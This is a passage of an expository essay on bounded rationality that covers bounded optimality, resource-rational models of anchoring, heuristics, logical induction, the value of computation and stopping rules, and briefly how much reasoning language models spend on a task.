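One option is to keep perfect rationality as the ideal and grade agents by how close they come. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with physics, where introductory models leave out friction and later ones add it. Researchers have proposed ways to measure how far an agent falls short. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.4 to rain and 0.7 to no rain. She should be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Her certain loss of 10 cents is one measure of how incoherent her probabilities are.

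But an agent can come closer to the ideal and do worse. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes an agent with three decision procedures, of which the slower ones give better answers. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent gets nothing if it has no answer by then.

| Running time | Quality of the answer | Chance of finishing in time | Expected result |
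|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

If the agent switches from the five-second procedure to the seven-second one, its answers become more like a perfect agent's, but its expected result falls.

This agent also became slower, so it arguably isn't closer to perfection, but correcting an error can make an agent do worse even when it loses no speed. Suppose a commuter's watch runs ten minutes fast and he underestimates the walk to the station by ten minutes. The errors cancel, and he catches his train. If he corrects only the watch, he has one error instead of two, and he misses the train. He should leave the watch alone unless he can also correct his estimate of the walk. Economists call this the problem of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster.

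Davis makes a similar point about statistical reasoning in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. Given the same resources, a rule of thumb sometimes does better than an approximation of the ideal probability calculation. Many psychologists assume instead that a limited mind should approximate that calculation as well as it can.

An ideal may not even exist. A week with 300 two-way decisions allows about 10⁹⁰ plans, and the philosopher John Pollock argued that no definition of "optimal" gives us reason to expect any of them to be optimal. He advised planners to start with a good-enough plan and keep looking for small improvements.

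Perfect rationality is still useful for measuring losses. We know that the satisficing house seller gave up 2% only because we could calculate what a perfect reasoner would have made.

### Paying for thought

Good pointed out in 1952 that following the rules of rational choice takes time and effort. He later used "type II rationality" to mean maximising expected utility after allowing for that time and effort. A type II agent wouldn't compute Savage's remote digit of π for a small prize, or rely on a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

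The standard is harder to apply when the agent has to choose what to think about. With three minutes left, our chess player would do best to examine only the line of play that reveals the winning move, but she can't tell which line that is without searching. Choosing the best thoughts can therefore be harder than the original problem. If she also has to account for the time this choice takes, she must decide how long to spend on it, which itself takes time, and so on without end.

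Good suggested a fairly simple procedure for directing the search in chess. Russell and Subramanian reply that it is far from optimal, and that an agent can't justify using it for a single move, because some other series of thoughts would have done better. A simple procedure makes sense as a policy for thousands of moves. They concede that Good may have had policies in mind, although his examples concern single decisions.

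### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian therefore judge programs instead of decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that the machine M can run.

Here **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the average utility of the outcome when program l runs on machine M in those environments. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because a slow program acts late and gets worse results.

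A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^(67 million) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score in chess tournaments on that computer, so the machine can always meet the standard. The best program may still make a certain blunder if every program that avoids it loses more elsewhere.

Their main example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The next letter arrives after a random interval, and if the machine has no answer for the current letter by then, it puts that letter in a reject bin. It can use neural networks that take from 1 to 40 seconds. In the simulation, a one-second network reads 59% of postcodes correctly, and a five-second network reads 99%.

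An existing sorter used a single network. Russell and Subramanian proved that this is the right design if the deadline is known, since the machine can run the most accurate network that will finish in time. When the deadline is random, it can help to run a quick network first and then slower ones, so that an answer is ready if the next letter comes early. They found an algorithm for finding the best sequence. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which the machine was most productive, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the intervals between letters became more variable.

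The proof covers only programs that run a fixed sequence of networks, which excludes a program that stops once it is confident of the postcode. Such a program might do better still. Any claim of bounded optimality likewise depends on which programs, machine and environments we include.

For harder problems, Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is some constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex class of environments,

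V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every other program l′.

V* is the worst result across all environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. So the program's design is sound, and it needs at most a fixed speedup to match any rival.

This standard allows one program to handle every kind of deadline. The program first runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a rival is built for a deadline of t seconds. The first method given at least t seconds gets less than 2t, and all the methods up to and including it take less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, the general program therefore has an equally good answer by time t. A factor of four is small, but the definition sets no limit on k or the required complexity, so a program could meet the standard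 and still be as useless in practice as the new 3-SAT algorithms.

### The best use of a human mind

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, look for the mental strategy h that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost],

where h has to be a strategy that a human brain can carry out. The cost is the value of the time and attention that the strategy takes away from other things. A researcher first describes the problem that people are solving and its ideal solution. She then lists the mental operations available and their costs, and works out which strategy strikes the best balance. Next she compares its predictions with what people do. If they disagree, she revises her assumptions and repeats the analysis, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic.

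Anchoring is the best-developed example. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked them about the number of African countries in the United Nations. The subjects' estimates were too close to the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from an initial number, the anchor, and don't adjust it enough.

In the resource-rational account, people start from a first guess, called the anchor, and adjust it in small steps until another step isn't worth the time. Suppose someone's first guess is 20 minutes too low and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The first step removes 4 minutes of error, but the eighth would remove only about 0.8. If a step is worth taking only when it removes at least one minute of error, they should stop after seven steps, with their estimate still about 4 minutes too low. The final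 estimate always errs toward the anchor, even when the person stops at the right time.

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018) tested this account with 30 people, six of whom they excluded for misunderstanding the task. The participants saw examples of a bus's departure times and then predicted when it would leave. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Their answers suggested that they started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and adjusted towards the true one. The table shows what share of that distance they covered.

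| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Time free** | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| **Time costly** | 19.6% | 42.5% |

Charging for time cut the adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%, with each figure averaged over the other condition. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the anchor.

The differences between conditions are better evidence than the percentages. The delays were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have predicted delays closer to the average than the true ones, and would have seemed to adjust too little. The differences show that people adjust more when accuracy is rewarded and less when taking longer is penalized, as the theory predicts, but not that they stop at exactly the best moment. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), the same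 researchers showed that one model of this kind can account for ten findings about anchoring.

### Rules that suit their surroundings

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a good fit between a rule and its environment "ecological rationality". By this standard, coherence does not count in a set of beliefs' favor, and a crude rule can be the best one available.

In an early example from 1979, the psychologist Robin Dawes predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Only two of the thirty happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all twelve unhappy couples did. Dawes gave both clues equal weight instead of calculating the best weights from data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gigerenzer's group later found that when there are few cases to learn from, counting the clues for and against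 can predict new cases better than linear regression, the standard method for calculating weights.

Crude weights can predict better than weights calculated by regression, because the calculated weights contain errors too. Suppose the correct weights for two unrelated clues are 1.2 and 0.8. Giving each clue a weight of 1 is wrong by 0.2 on both. If weights calculated from 20 cases are typically wrong by 0.5, equal weights will predict better. The errors in the calculated weights shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so regression needs about 125 cases to predict as well as equal weights.

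This argument differs from Simon's, because the simple rule would do better even if computing took no time or effort. A perfect reasoner who expected the weights to be similar would start near equal weights and move away from them as evidence came in. If her expectation was sound, she would on average do at least as well as the simple rule, so the argument doesn't prove that ignorance is an advantage. The simple rule in effect assumes similar weights, and it fails where one clue matters far more than the rest. An agent that moves between environments therefore needs some way to tell which rule fits, and ecological rationality by itself doesn't provide one.

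### Learning about logic and about oneself

All these standards compare an agent with the best choice, program or rule for its situation. That is difficult when the agent is uncertain about mathematics, or when its situation includes predictions of what it will do. Another approach is to ask whether the agent learns well over time.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a standard for beliefs about mathematics. Each day the agent sets prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, while a separate program gradually proves theorems. The prices are the agent's probabilities. The agent meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the agent keeps pricing tickets at 20 cents for statements that a particular remote digit of π is 7. If those digits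 are as unpredictable as they seem, a trader can sell the agent a ticket on every one, taking in 20 cents each time and paying out 10 on average. To meet the standard, the agent has to bring its price down to 10 cents in the long run, but it doesn't have to know any digit before it can compute it.

An agent with good probabilities can still choose badly, because it gets no evidence about what an option would bring if it never takes it, and its beliefs about that option can stay wrong forever. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, therefore set a standard for the choices themselves. At each of a series of decisions, their agent picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives one. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and predict its reward.

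The agent has to satisfy two conditions. In the long run, its estimates mustn't be higher on average than the rewards it gets. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent has to keep testing it. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it has stated or its whole balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, deducts the bid from that account and adds the reward received. It also gives every hypothesis a small allowance in each round. The allowances shrink towards zero, but each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even a failed hypothesis eventually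 gets another test.

Suppose the agent can take 60 cents or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays $1 if the digit is 1. One hypothesis recommends the 60 cents and correctly states a reward of 60 cents. Another recommends the bet and states a reward of 90 cents. The second can outbid the first whenever it has more than 60 cents, but its bets bring in only 50 cents on average, so it soon runs out of money. With Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowance, it would win only about a dozen auctions in the first million rounds.

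They prove several results about agents that meet the two conditions:

- The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but in general it does need more.
- If some option always guarantees a certain reward and is easy to identify, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that much.
- If an option's rewards look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent learns to do at least as well as their average.
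- When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle into almost any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself.

Under the last theorem, two agents could settle into cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. They could also end up defecting almost all the time.

The standard also handles a choice that perfect rationality can't settle. An agent can take 50 cents or an option that pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know what it was about to choose. If it was about to take the 50 cents, the other option would be worth $1, so it should switch. But then the other option would be worth nothing, so it should switch back. An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions learns to take the 50 cents almost every time.

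Unlike a bounded-optimal program, such an agent can be built without knowing its environment in advance. But the guarantees cover only the long run, so an agent could choose badly for a million rounds, then start choosing well, and still meet the standard. The standard is therefore a poor test of any single decision, or of an agent with little time left to learn.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

When an agent can't meet a standard, philosophers disagree about whether the standard is wrong or the agent merely has an excuse. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe is trapped under a ten-ton truck and Beth is standing nearby. Few people would say that Beth ought to lift the truck, because she can't. Paul Thagard argued in 1982 that principles of reasoning, too, shouldn't require more than human psychology allows. If he is right, someone who fails to check 140 beliefs for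 consistency hasn't reasoned badly.

Cherniak agreed that the standard should be lower. In his view, a rational person must sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs, but it would be irrational to spend her life looking for them all. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that this was too lenient, since someone who removed a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would meet the standard. Cherniak's theory sets a higher standard when the relevant beliefs are easy to recall. A person who has just said that the shop closes at four has less excuse for planning to arrive at five than one who read the opening hours last year.

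Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that some standards don't depend on ability. Suppose a mother can't bring herself to face strong evidence that her son committed a crime. The evidence still supports his guilt, and believing he is guilty is still the justified attitude. They added that a teacher can set a standard for an A that most students can't reach. That example is weaker, because some students can reach the standard, and one that no possible student could reach would be absurd.

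We can account for both the truck and the trial without lowering every standard. What Beth should do depends on what she can do, but the mother's strength doesn't affect what the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction for arithmetic. The axioms determine which sums are correct for children and adults alike, but nobody would teach a child by reciting them. Logic and evidence likewise determine whether a limited reasoner's conclusion is correct. Her abilities determine what advice to give her and whether to blame her, so "ought implies can" is plausible as a rule about advice and blame.

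What an agent "can" do depends on what we hold fixed. Beth can't lift the truck with her hands but might manage with a jack. A student may be unable to follow a proof today but able to follow it after a course. If standards always fell with ability, people could reduce what they owed by letting their skills decay. Bounded optimality involves the same choice, because somebody has to decide whether the machine M includes a notebook, an internet connection or time to practise. Two people can disagree about whether an agent did its best because they hold different things fixed.

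### Is "optimal given its limits" only an excuse?

Nobody knows the bounded-optimal chess program for a machine with 8 megabytes. Russell and Subramanian concede that finding such programs is probably hard when there are many to consider. Bounded optimality may therefore be as unreachable for designers as perfection is for agents. But we can often show that a program isn't optimal by finding a better one for the same machine, as Russell and Subramanian did with the mail sorter, even if we don't know the best one.

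Lieder and Griffiths argue that people don't have to solve the optimisation problem in their heads, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good strategies for most human decisions. In Stigler's account, by contrast, a car buyer weighs the cost of every further search. Because evolution and learning are limited too, Lieder and Griffiths also define a weaker standard, the best strategy given the information that evolution and experience have provided. They don't expect people to meet even that standard perfectly.

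A second worry, which is mathematically correct, is that a theorist can make any behaviour optimal by choosing the costs afterwards. If someone uses a foolish strategy, we need only assume that every other strategy would have taken her more effort than it was worth. The theory makes testable claims only if researchers set the costs independently, as they did in the bus experiment, or use costs estimated from one task to predict behaviour in another.

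With the costs fixed, people sometimes fail the test. When they are rewarded for judging quickly and accurately which way a cloud of dots is moving, they tend to gather more evidence than they should. In a planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and their planning steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. The analysis has also led to the discovery of a rule for choosing between gambles, which came from a computer search for good strategies. The rule is to consider only the most likely outcome and take the first gamble whose payoff for that outcome is high enough. Researchers then found that people use this rule in the kind of problem for which it is optimal.

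The objection that "optimal given limits" merely relabels mistakes is stronger. In the guessing game with the symbols X and O, X appears 70% of the time, and people guess it only about that often. Edward Vul and colleagues proposed in 2014 that people decide by imagining a possible outcome and acting on it. Someone who imagines one outcome per guess will guess X 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time. Imagining three and going with the majority would raise her accuracy only to 61%, which may not be worth the time. Consistent with this, people guess X more often when the stakes are higher. But always guessing X requires no imagining and is right 70% of the time. The model justifies imagining one outcome instead of three, but not imagining outcomes at all. Davis objects more generally that showing why a strategy is worth using doesn't explain how people develop it.

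Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a way to model the mind, not as a new standard for judging people. That limit is sensible, because whether a tradeoff is good depends on whose interests are counted. In an experiment that Birte Englich and colleagues published in 2006, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter in an invented case. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low number chose about five. A judge who starts from a high number and stops adjusting early saves time, but the defendant serves the extra months. Her strategy might be the best use of her effort under her utility function and a bad one under his, so someone has to choose a utility function before Russell and Subramanian's formula can be used to judge it.

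## Deciding how long to think

A chess player with three minutes on her clock has to decide when to stop thinking and move. Thinking longer might lead her to a better move, but it leaves less time for the rest of the game. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it evaluated 200 million positions a second and Kasparov evaluated about three, according to *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017). Kasparov still lost by only 3.5 to 2.5, because he chose well what to think about and when to stop.

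### Putting a price on a thought

Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory in which an agent treats each step of thought like a purchase. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from one more step, minus the cost of that step:

VOC(c) = E[highest expected utility after step c] − highest expected utility now − cost(c)

The agent doesn't know what the step will reveal, so it averages over the possible results, assuming it will pick the best-looking option after each one. A step that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit.

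To decide how long to think, the agent estimates the value of each step of thinking it could take, carries out the best one, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops when no single step or series of steps would bring enough benefit to justify the time and computation it would use. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) uses the same trade-off to define resource-rational thinking.

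Which option the agent should think about first depends on its other options. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out what either is worth subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If there are no other options, the agent should examine A first, which leaves it with 1.05 on average. Starting with B leaves it with 1.01, and choosing B unexamined leaves it with 1. If there is also a third option that is certain to be worth 1, the agent should start with B, for an average of 1.20 rather than the 1.14 it would get by starting with A, because it can fall back on the third option if B is worth only 0.25. The agent therefore can't decide what to examine first by scoring each option separately.

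### When evidence is free

Good's theorem is that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a lone agent that chooses by expected utility. The example of the walker with the umbrella shows why. Each entry below is the chance of a given sky multiplied by the average utility of the choice made under that sky.

| | Clouds | No clouds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 1.40 | 5.60 | 7.00 |
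| Umbrella | 2.28 | 3.72 | 6.00 |
| Best choice for each sky | 2.28 | 5.60 | 7.88 |

If the walker doesn't look, she has to pick one row. If she looks, she can take the larger entry in each column, and the sum of those entries is at least as large as the total of any single row. The sum is greater unless the same row is best in every column, in which case looking would never change her mind. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, made a closely related argument in 1931, decades before Good.

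When looking takes effort, the walker has to compare the utility she would lose by looking with the 0.88 she expects to gain. If the only window is up three flights of stairs and she would give up 1 unit of utility to avoid the climb, she should leave without looking. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* points out that Good limited the theorem to evidence for which the utility lost in collecting and using it is negligible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a free 900-page report if reading it takes significant time and effort.

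The theorem also requires that the agent can trust its later self to use the evidence well, so someone who panics at bad news may be right not to check her investments every day. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists another condition, that the agent's choices don't affect which state of the world it is in. This fails in games, because other players react. Wheeler describes a game in which a player earns 2 if neither side knows the state of the world. If she learns it, and her opponent knows she has, she earns at most 1.5, because he expects her to use the information and changes his move.

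Wheeler also describes a case with only one player, who thinks Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is somewhere between 10% and 90% and won't be more precise. A bet pays her €1 if a fair coin matches the result (heads and a win, or tails and no win) and costs her €1 otherwise. Before the toss, her chance of winning the bet is exactly a half, whatever Germany's chance is. Once she sees the coin, her chance of winning the bet is anywhere from 10% to 90%, whichever way the coin landed. If she judges bets by their worst case, she will then pay 50 cents to escape a bet she had valued at zero, so she would rather not see the coin. The problem comes from judging by the worst case, and an agent with a single probability for Germany would have no reason to avoid seeing the coin.

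Good's theorem concerns facts about the world, while thinking only works out the consequences of facts the agent already has. A logically omniscient agent already knows those consequences, so thinking is worth nothing to it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe a case where the usual calculation of information's value gives an odd result. A safe contains a secret number worth $1 million to the agent, and the combination is a string of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits contain no information about the secret, so the calculation gives them no value. But an agent that tries one combination a second would need up to about 35,000 years to open the safe without those digits, and up to about 12 days with them.

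### How many samples to take

Suppose an agent must choose between two answers that seem equally likely. It can draw independent samples, each of which indicates the right answer with probability 0.7, and it picks the answer that most of them indicate. A correct answer earns 100 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and each sample subtracts 2 points.

With three samples, the majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The total probability is 0.784, so the agent's expected value is 78.4. Subtracting 6 for the samples leaves a net value of 72.4.

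| Samples | Chance of being right | Net value at a cost of 2 | Net value at a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 73.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 73.4 | 59.4 |

The agent should stop at five samples and accept being wrong about 16% of the time. Two more would add 3.7 but cost 4. If samples cost 4 each, it should stop at three and accept being wrong about 22% of the time.

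The table leaves out even numbers because a second sample is useless by itself. It either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and either way the agent can't expect to do better than by following the first. An agent that considers only one more sample at a time will therefore stop after the first and get 68.0. It has to consider two more samples together to see that they add 8.4 and subtract 4.

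Fixing the number of samples in advance is also wasteful, because if the first three of five agree, the last two can't change the majority. The best rule is to keep sampling until one answer is three ahead. An agent that follows it is right 92.7% of the time, draws 6.4 samples on average and nets 79.9.

Hay and colleagues proved that, under the best policy, the average number of steps an agent spends thinking is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Here perfect information would raise the agent's expectation from 50 to 100, so the average can't exceed 25. Even so, about one run in 250 takes more than 25 samples, and the agent then spends more than perfect information was worth at the start. It should still continue, because the money is already spent and a tie leaves it exactly where it began.

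A good stopping rule can also make two reasonable people disagree. Halpern and colleagues use the effort of taking in evidence to explain why first impressions matter so much. Suppose two jurors both stop listening when one side is three pieces of evidence ahead. The first starts out one piece in favour of innocence, and the second starts neutral. They hear two pieces of evidence for innocence and then five for guilt. After the first two pieces, the first juror has innocence three ahead, so he stops listening and votes to acquit. The second hears all seven, which puts guilt three ahead, and votes to convict.

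### When giving up is rational

Halpern and colleagues also describe a bet on whether a number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. A perfectly rational agent never passes, because it always knows whether the number is prime.

Suppose a woman without a computer gets a 12-digit number that, as far as she can tell, is as likely to be prime as not. Guessing would earn her nothing on average, so passing is better. She could find out by dividing the number by every prime below a million, but there are 78,498 of them. If the number is prime and each division takes a minute, she will need more than 160 eight-hour days and earn about $6 a day. Unless her time is worth very little, she should take the $1, even though she learned at school how to find the answer. With a laptop she could find it in under a second, so she shouldn't pass.

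The best choice also depends on the odds. Only about one 12-digit number in 27 is prime, so if someone picked the number at random, she could say "not prime" without thinking and win more than $900 on average. Pass and Halpern's version, in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, rules out this shortcut. The number is odd and has n binary digits, giving up pays $10, and a wrong answer costs $10,000 × n. For large n, someone who always says "not prime" loses about $28,000 on average, so an agent that can't spare the computation should give up.

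Describing such a choice mathematically raises a puzzle. If the woman could choose a method after seeing the number, the best method would be to say the right answer, but she doesn't know which answer is right. Halpern and colleagues therefore let an agent assign probabilities to how long a program will run and whether its output will be correct. Some of the possibilities contradict arithmetic, as when someone gives a 20% chance to 91 being prime (it is 7 × 13).

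### Thinking about how long to think

Working out the table of samples also takes thought. Five samples are worth 5.7 more than one, so if the effort of calculating outweighs that gain, an agent with only one question to answer should skip the calculation and take a single sample. But it can't know whether to skip the calculation without doing it. The chess player faced the same regress in choosing what to think about, and it may be the paradox that Savage suspected.

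Nobody has a general solution to the problem of deciding how long to think, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) observes that doing some reasoning about what to think about can work better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly.

The simplest method is one-step lookahead, in which the agent treats each step of thought as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues proved that if this method recommends thinking, the best policy does too, so the method can stop too early but never too late. Callaway and colleagues note that one-step lookahead is exactly right when each step adds less than the one before. They give an example where it fails, in which an official must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to make staying look safe, while two or three might be, so an official who looks only one step ahead runs none.

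One-step lookahead can also show when further thinking isn't worthwhile. Suppose an agent is choosing between an option with a known chance of success and one whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If each simulation of the uncertain option costs 1% of the prize, a result by Hay and colleagues implies that the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations.

An agent can also learn a stopping rule from practice. Callaway and colleagues used the fact that the benefit of further thought normally lies between the gain from one more step and the gain from perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. In the sampling example, an agent with one sample would gain nothing from a second alone and 30 from perfect information, while continuing under the best rule is worth 11.9 after costs. Their program learns how much weight to give each of the two gains and how heavily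 to count the cost.

They tested it on a task in which the program predicted one of two outcomes, winning 1 point if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. Before predicting, it could make up to 29 observations, each of which took points off its score. After 500 training rounds of 2,500 practice decisions each, its score was at most 5.19% below the best possible, and it beat one-step lookahead by an average of 20.3%. The agent still needs computation to work out how long to think, but it does that computation in advance, during training, and uses the result for many decisions. This makes sense for a chess player, who will face thousands of similar choices, but much less sense for someone deciding whether to emigrate.

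An agent can also use an algorithm that it can interrupt at any time, like the program in the previous section that ran methods for longer and longer deadlines. The chess engine Stockfish works this way. It searches one move deep, then two, then three, and always has ready the best move it has found so far. The agent doesn't have to predict how long the search will take, and can stop when the clock runs low. If there is no deadline, it still has to choose when to stop. It could stop when its answer stops changing, but that may be too early, because a chess engine can choose the same move at several depths and then change it when the search reaches a trap.

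### How well people judge it

People think longer when thinking is more useful. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues studied more than 12 million online games. For each position, they had the chess engine Stockfish choose a move after a shallow search and again after a deep one, typically 1 and 15 moves deep. They used the difference in quality between the two moves to measure how much thinking could help. Players spent more time on positions where thinking could help more, and the relationship was stronger among better players.

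This shows that players adjust in the right direction, but not that they think for the right length of time. Laboratory tasks can test whether people stop at the right point, because the researchers know what each piece of information is worth. In one task, participants draw beads from a jar to find out which of two colours is more common. In another, they do the same by uncovering boxes in a grid of 25. The researchers calculate the best point to stop and compare it with where participants do stop.

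In a review of such studies, *Active information sampling in health and disease*, Attaallah, Petitet and Husain (2025) found that people often take too many samples when samples are expensive and too few when they are cheap or free. *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment* reports both errors in the same healthy adults. It also reports that people who felt that their memory or thinking was getting worse took more samples than the healthy group. They took about the right number when samples were cheap, but exceeded it by even more than the healthy group when samples were expensive.

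Attaallah and colleagues suggest that boredom and fatigue could make people stop early, and that curiosity could keep them going. Neither explains the whole pattern, because boredom and fatigue should reduce sampling at every price, and curiosity should increase it at every price. A simpler possibility is that people respond to the price, but not enough. The two errors can be told apart in the data because people who sample too much are accurate but end up with less money, while people who sample too little make mistakes that another cheap sample would probably have prevented.

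Taking very few samples isn't always a mistake. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) analyses the model from the previous section, in which a mind imagines possible outcomes and goes with the majority. Unlike the samples in the earlier example, these add no new evidence, so even a thousand can't make the mind more accurate than its beliefs allow. If its confidence in the more probable answer is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, it will be right 67% of the time with one sample, 70% with three and 75% with an unlimited number.

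The extra samples also take time that the mind could spend on other decisions. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, Vul and colleagues calculate that one sample is best if acting on a decision takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. When wrong answers lose nothing, it can be best not to think at all. Someone who has 100 seconds, needs one second to act and earns $1 for each right answer can guess 100 times and expect $50 if each guess has an even chance of being right. If she spends a second thinking before each action, she has time for only 50 answers and can earn at most $50.

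Vul and colleagues cite evidence that people do behave like this, from an analysis of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted seven new ones. Their average answers matched an ideal calculation that weighs every possible sorting rule, but each person answered as if they had picked one rule, or a few, and applied it throughout. This fits the theory, but Vul and colleagues assumed a range of values for how long each sample takes instead of measuring it, so the data don't show that stopping so soon was the best use of people's time.

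### Language models that think too much or too little

Language models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but each extra word takes time and money. Some systems also ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, like the majority vote in the sampling example. But a model's mistakes aren't independent. If it gets 70% of questions right every time and the other 30% wrong every time, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%, so a single sample is best no matter how little extra samples cost.

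A model that thinks too much does work that doesn't improve its answer. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an AI agent that had to replace one icon on a web page with another that the page already used. This required changing two lines, but the agent spent several minutes rereading the icon library, the site's folders and its own earlier work before making the correct edit. They measure such waste by dividing the unnecessary effort by the least effort that would have been enough, so a score of 4 means the agent used five times the effort it needed.

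Yin and Feng's remedy is to estimate quickly what the task requires, do the minimum, check the result, and look at more files only if the check fails. In a simulation of 121 edits, this approach succeeded every time. The most thorough strategy did too, but the new approach cost 85% less and opened 92% fewer files. It also cost 16% less than a strategy that already adapted its reading to the task. The large savings over the thorough strategy partly reflect how wasteful that strategy was, since Yin and Feng designed it too. When they tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a real software library, it also read more than it needed to, though less excessively.

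Starting with the minimum is safe here because the agent does more if a check fails. Many questions have no such test, and an agent that stops too soon may never find out that it did. Checking also takes time, so *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which presents an agent that operates a computer through its screen, lists verification with reasoning, using tools and gathering information as activities that must be worth the time they take.

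Thinking too little is harder to spot, because it can occur even in a long answer. Yue Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models working on difficult mathematics often dropped a promising approach after a few lines and started another. Their wrong answers tended to be longer than their right ones and to switch approach more often. Discouraging the models from switching made them more accurate. Varying how much a model reasons is therefore a better test of which error it is making than the length of its answer. The model was thinking too much if it is just as accurate with less reasoning, and too little if more reasoning improves its accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.

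Models sometimes reduce their effort as a problem gets harder. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs. As the puzzles grew, the models reasoned for longer up to a point, then for less time, while their accuracy fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' ability to reason. Critics replied that some of the puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write. A tower of 15 discs takes at least 32,767 moves, and a model that can't write them all gains nothing by working out the first few thousand. Like the woman with the 12-digit number, it may do better to give up early.

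## Working out what an enhancement is worth to one agent

A cognitive enhancement is any change that raises an agent's capacity to reason, remember or learn, whether by drug, training, tool or hardware. A perfect reasoner gains nothing from one, because it already draws every conclusion instantly and without error. It could still gain from new evidence, which it might get through better eyesight or by looking out of the window before a walk. A bounded agent may gain a lot from thinking faster or more accurately, or it may gain nothing. For instance, a model that can't write out every move of the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi won't finish the puzzle however well it reasons.

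### Comparing the best plans before and after

Let V*(r) be the best net value that an agent with resources r can achieve:

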